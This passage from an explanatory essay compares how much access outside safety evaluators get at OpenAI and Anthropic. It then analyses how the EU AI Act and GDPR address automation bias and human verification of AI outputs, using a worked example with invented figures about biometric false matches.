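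The AI commentator Zvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, each listing the questions they could not assess. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

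| | METR's review, May | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewers see | Documents and answers that Anthropic supplied | Internal tools much like those of Anthropic's risk staff | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Conversations with staff | A shared message channel | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, and others only once OpenAI is involved |
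| Publication | Anthropic could veto it | No veto, but redactions in narrow categories | Possible redactions, and limits on using what staff say |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but critics say the November terms fall short of that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI approves the members of many of the research teams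 and that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledges the narrower scope in a footnote.

Von Arx's objection about Slack is strong because OpenAI restarted its tests in July while leaders did not know what their staff had seen. An assessor limited to approved interviews would probably hear what the leaders believed, while one who could search the company's messages might find what the leaders had missed.

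Reviewers with more access also have more to read. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI, spending six days on site over three visits. According to Mother Jones, there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' reports often omitted key details, made mistakes or sounded too confident. The investigators, who were there to provide independent judgement, therefore depended on AI output that they could not fully check. Four months inside a company should help with that, but by early December 2026 neither company's arrangement was two months old, so it is too soon to judge the arrangements by what the reviewers have caught.

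### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, education and criminal proceedings. Under Article 14, the *provider*, the company that develops a system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and must enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

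Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for placing this duty on the provider instead of the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, or at least for not placing it on both. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, which also affect automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles together should oblige deployers to address it as well.

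Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that providers will meet the duty with just a notice. Vicente and Matute's results suggest that a notice might reduce people's errors, but not to the level of people working without AI. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 demands *effective* oversight, providers should have to take measures that actually reduce the bias. They want the technical standards under the Act to refer to the current state of research, so that the requirements change as evidence accumulates.

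A regulator would find a breach hard to prove, because one bad decision does not establish a bias, and people may disagree about what the right decision was in areas such as fair hiring. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could look for lapses of attention in records of how long each decision took. This would catch somebody who approves a loan in two seconds, but it would have missed the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot had, since they took as long as the others and still found fewer defects.

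The Act's explicit emphasis on over-reliance could also push too far the other way. A provider worried about compliance might design a system that encourages people to reject its output, and the deployer and the people affected would lose the benefit of good advice. The Act doesn't mention algorithm aversion, and Laux and Ruschemeier think this omission may reflect a choice to tolerate human error as long as humans keep control.

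The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also bears directly on deference, because it restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the final decision rested decisively on an automated score, even if a person formally made it. Under that test, a loan officer who always defers to the score would not count for much as a safeguard. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions in the court's sense.

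The AI Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras against a watch list. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The Act originally applied these high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as biometric identification.

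Having verifiers check separately prevents them from copying a colleague's answer, but it does not supply missing facts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system produces 100 false matches. In 70 of them, the two faces differ in a way that a careful officer notices 80% of the time. In the other 30, the faces are so alike that nobody could tell them apart using the images.

| Who checks | False matches that they confirm |
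|---|---|
| One officer with the images | 44 |
| Two officers, separately, with the same images | About 33 |
| Three officers, separately, with the same images | About 31 |
| One officer with the images, and one who checks where the person was and catches 80% of all false matches | About 9 |

A second officer with the same images removes some careless confirmations but none of the 30 lookalikes, and a third adds almost nothing. Each extra officer also wrongly rejects some true matches. If each rejects 5% of them, two together will reject nearly 10%.

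Article 14(5) requires competent people to check separately, but does not require them to have different information. A deployer could comply by having two trained officers look at the same pair of photographs in different rooms. To catch the lookalikes, at least one officer would need to know something the camera did not record, such as that the person on the watch list was in prison that day.
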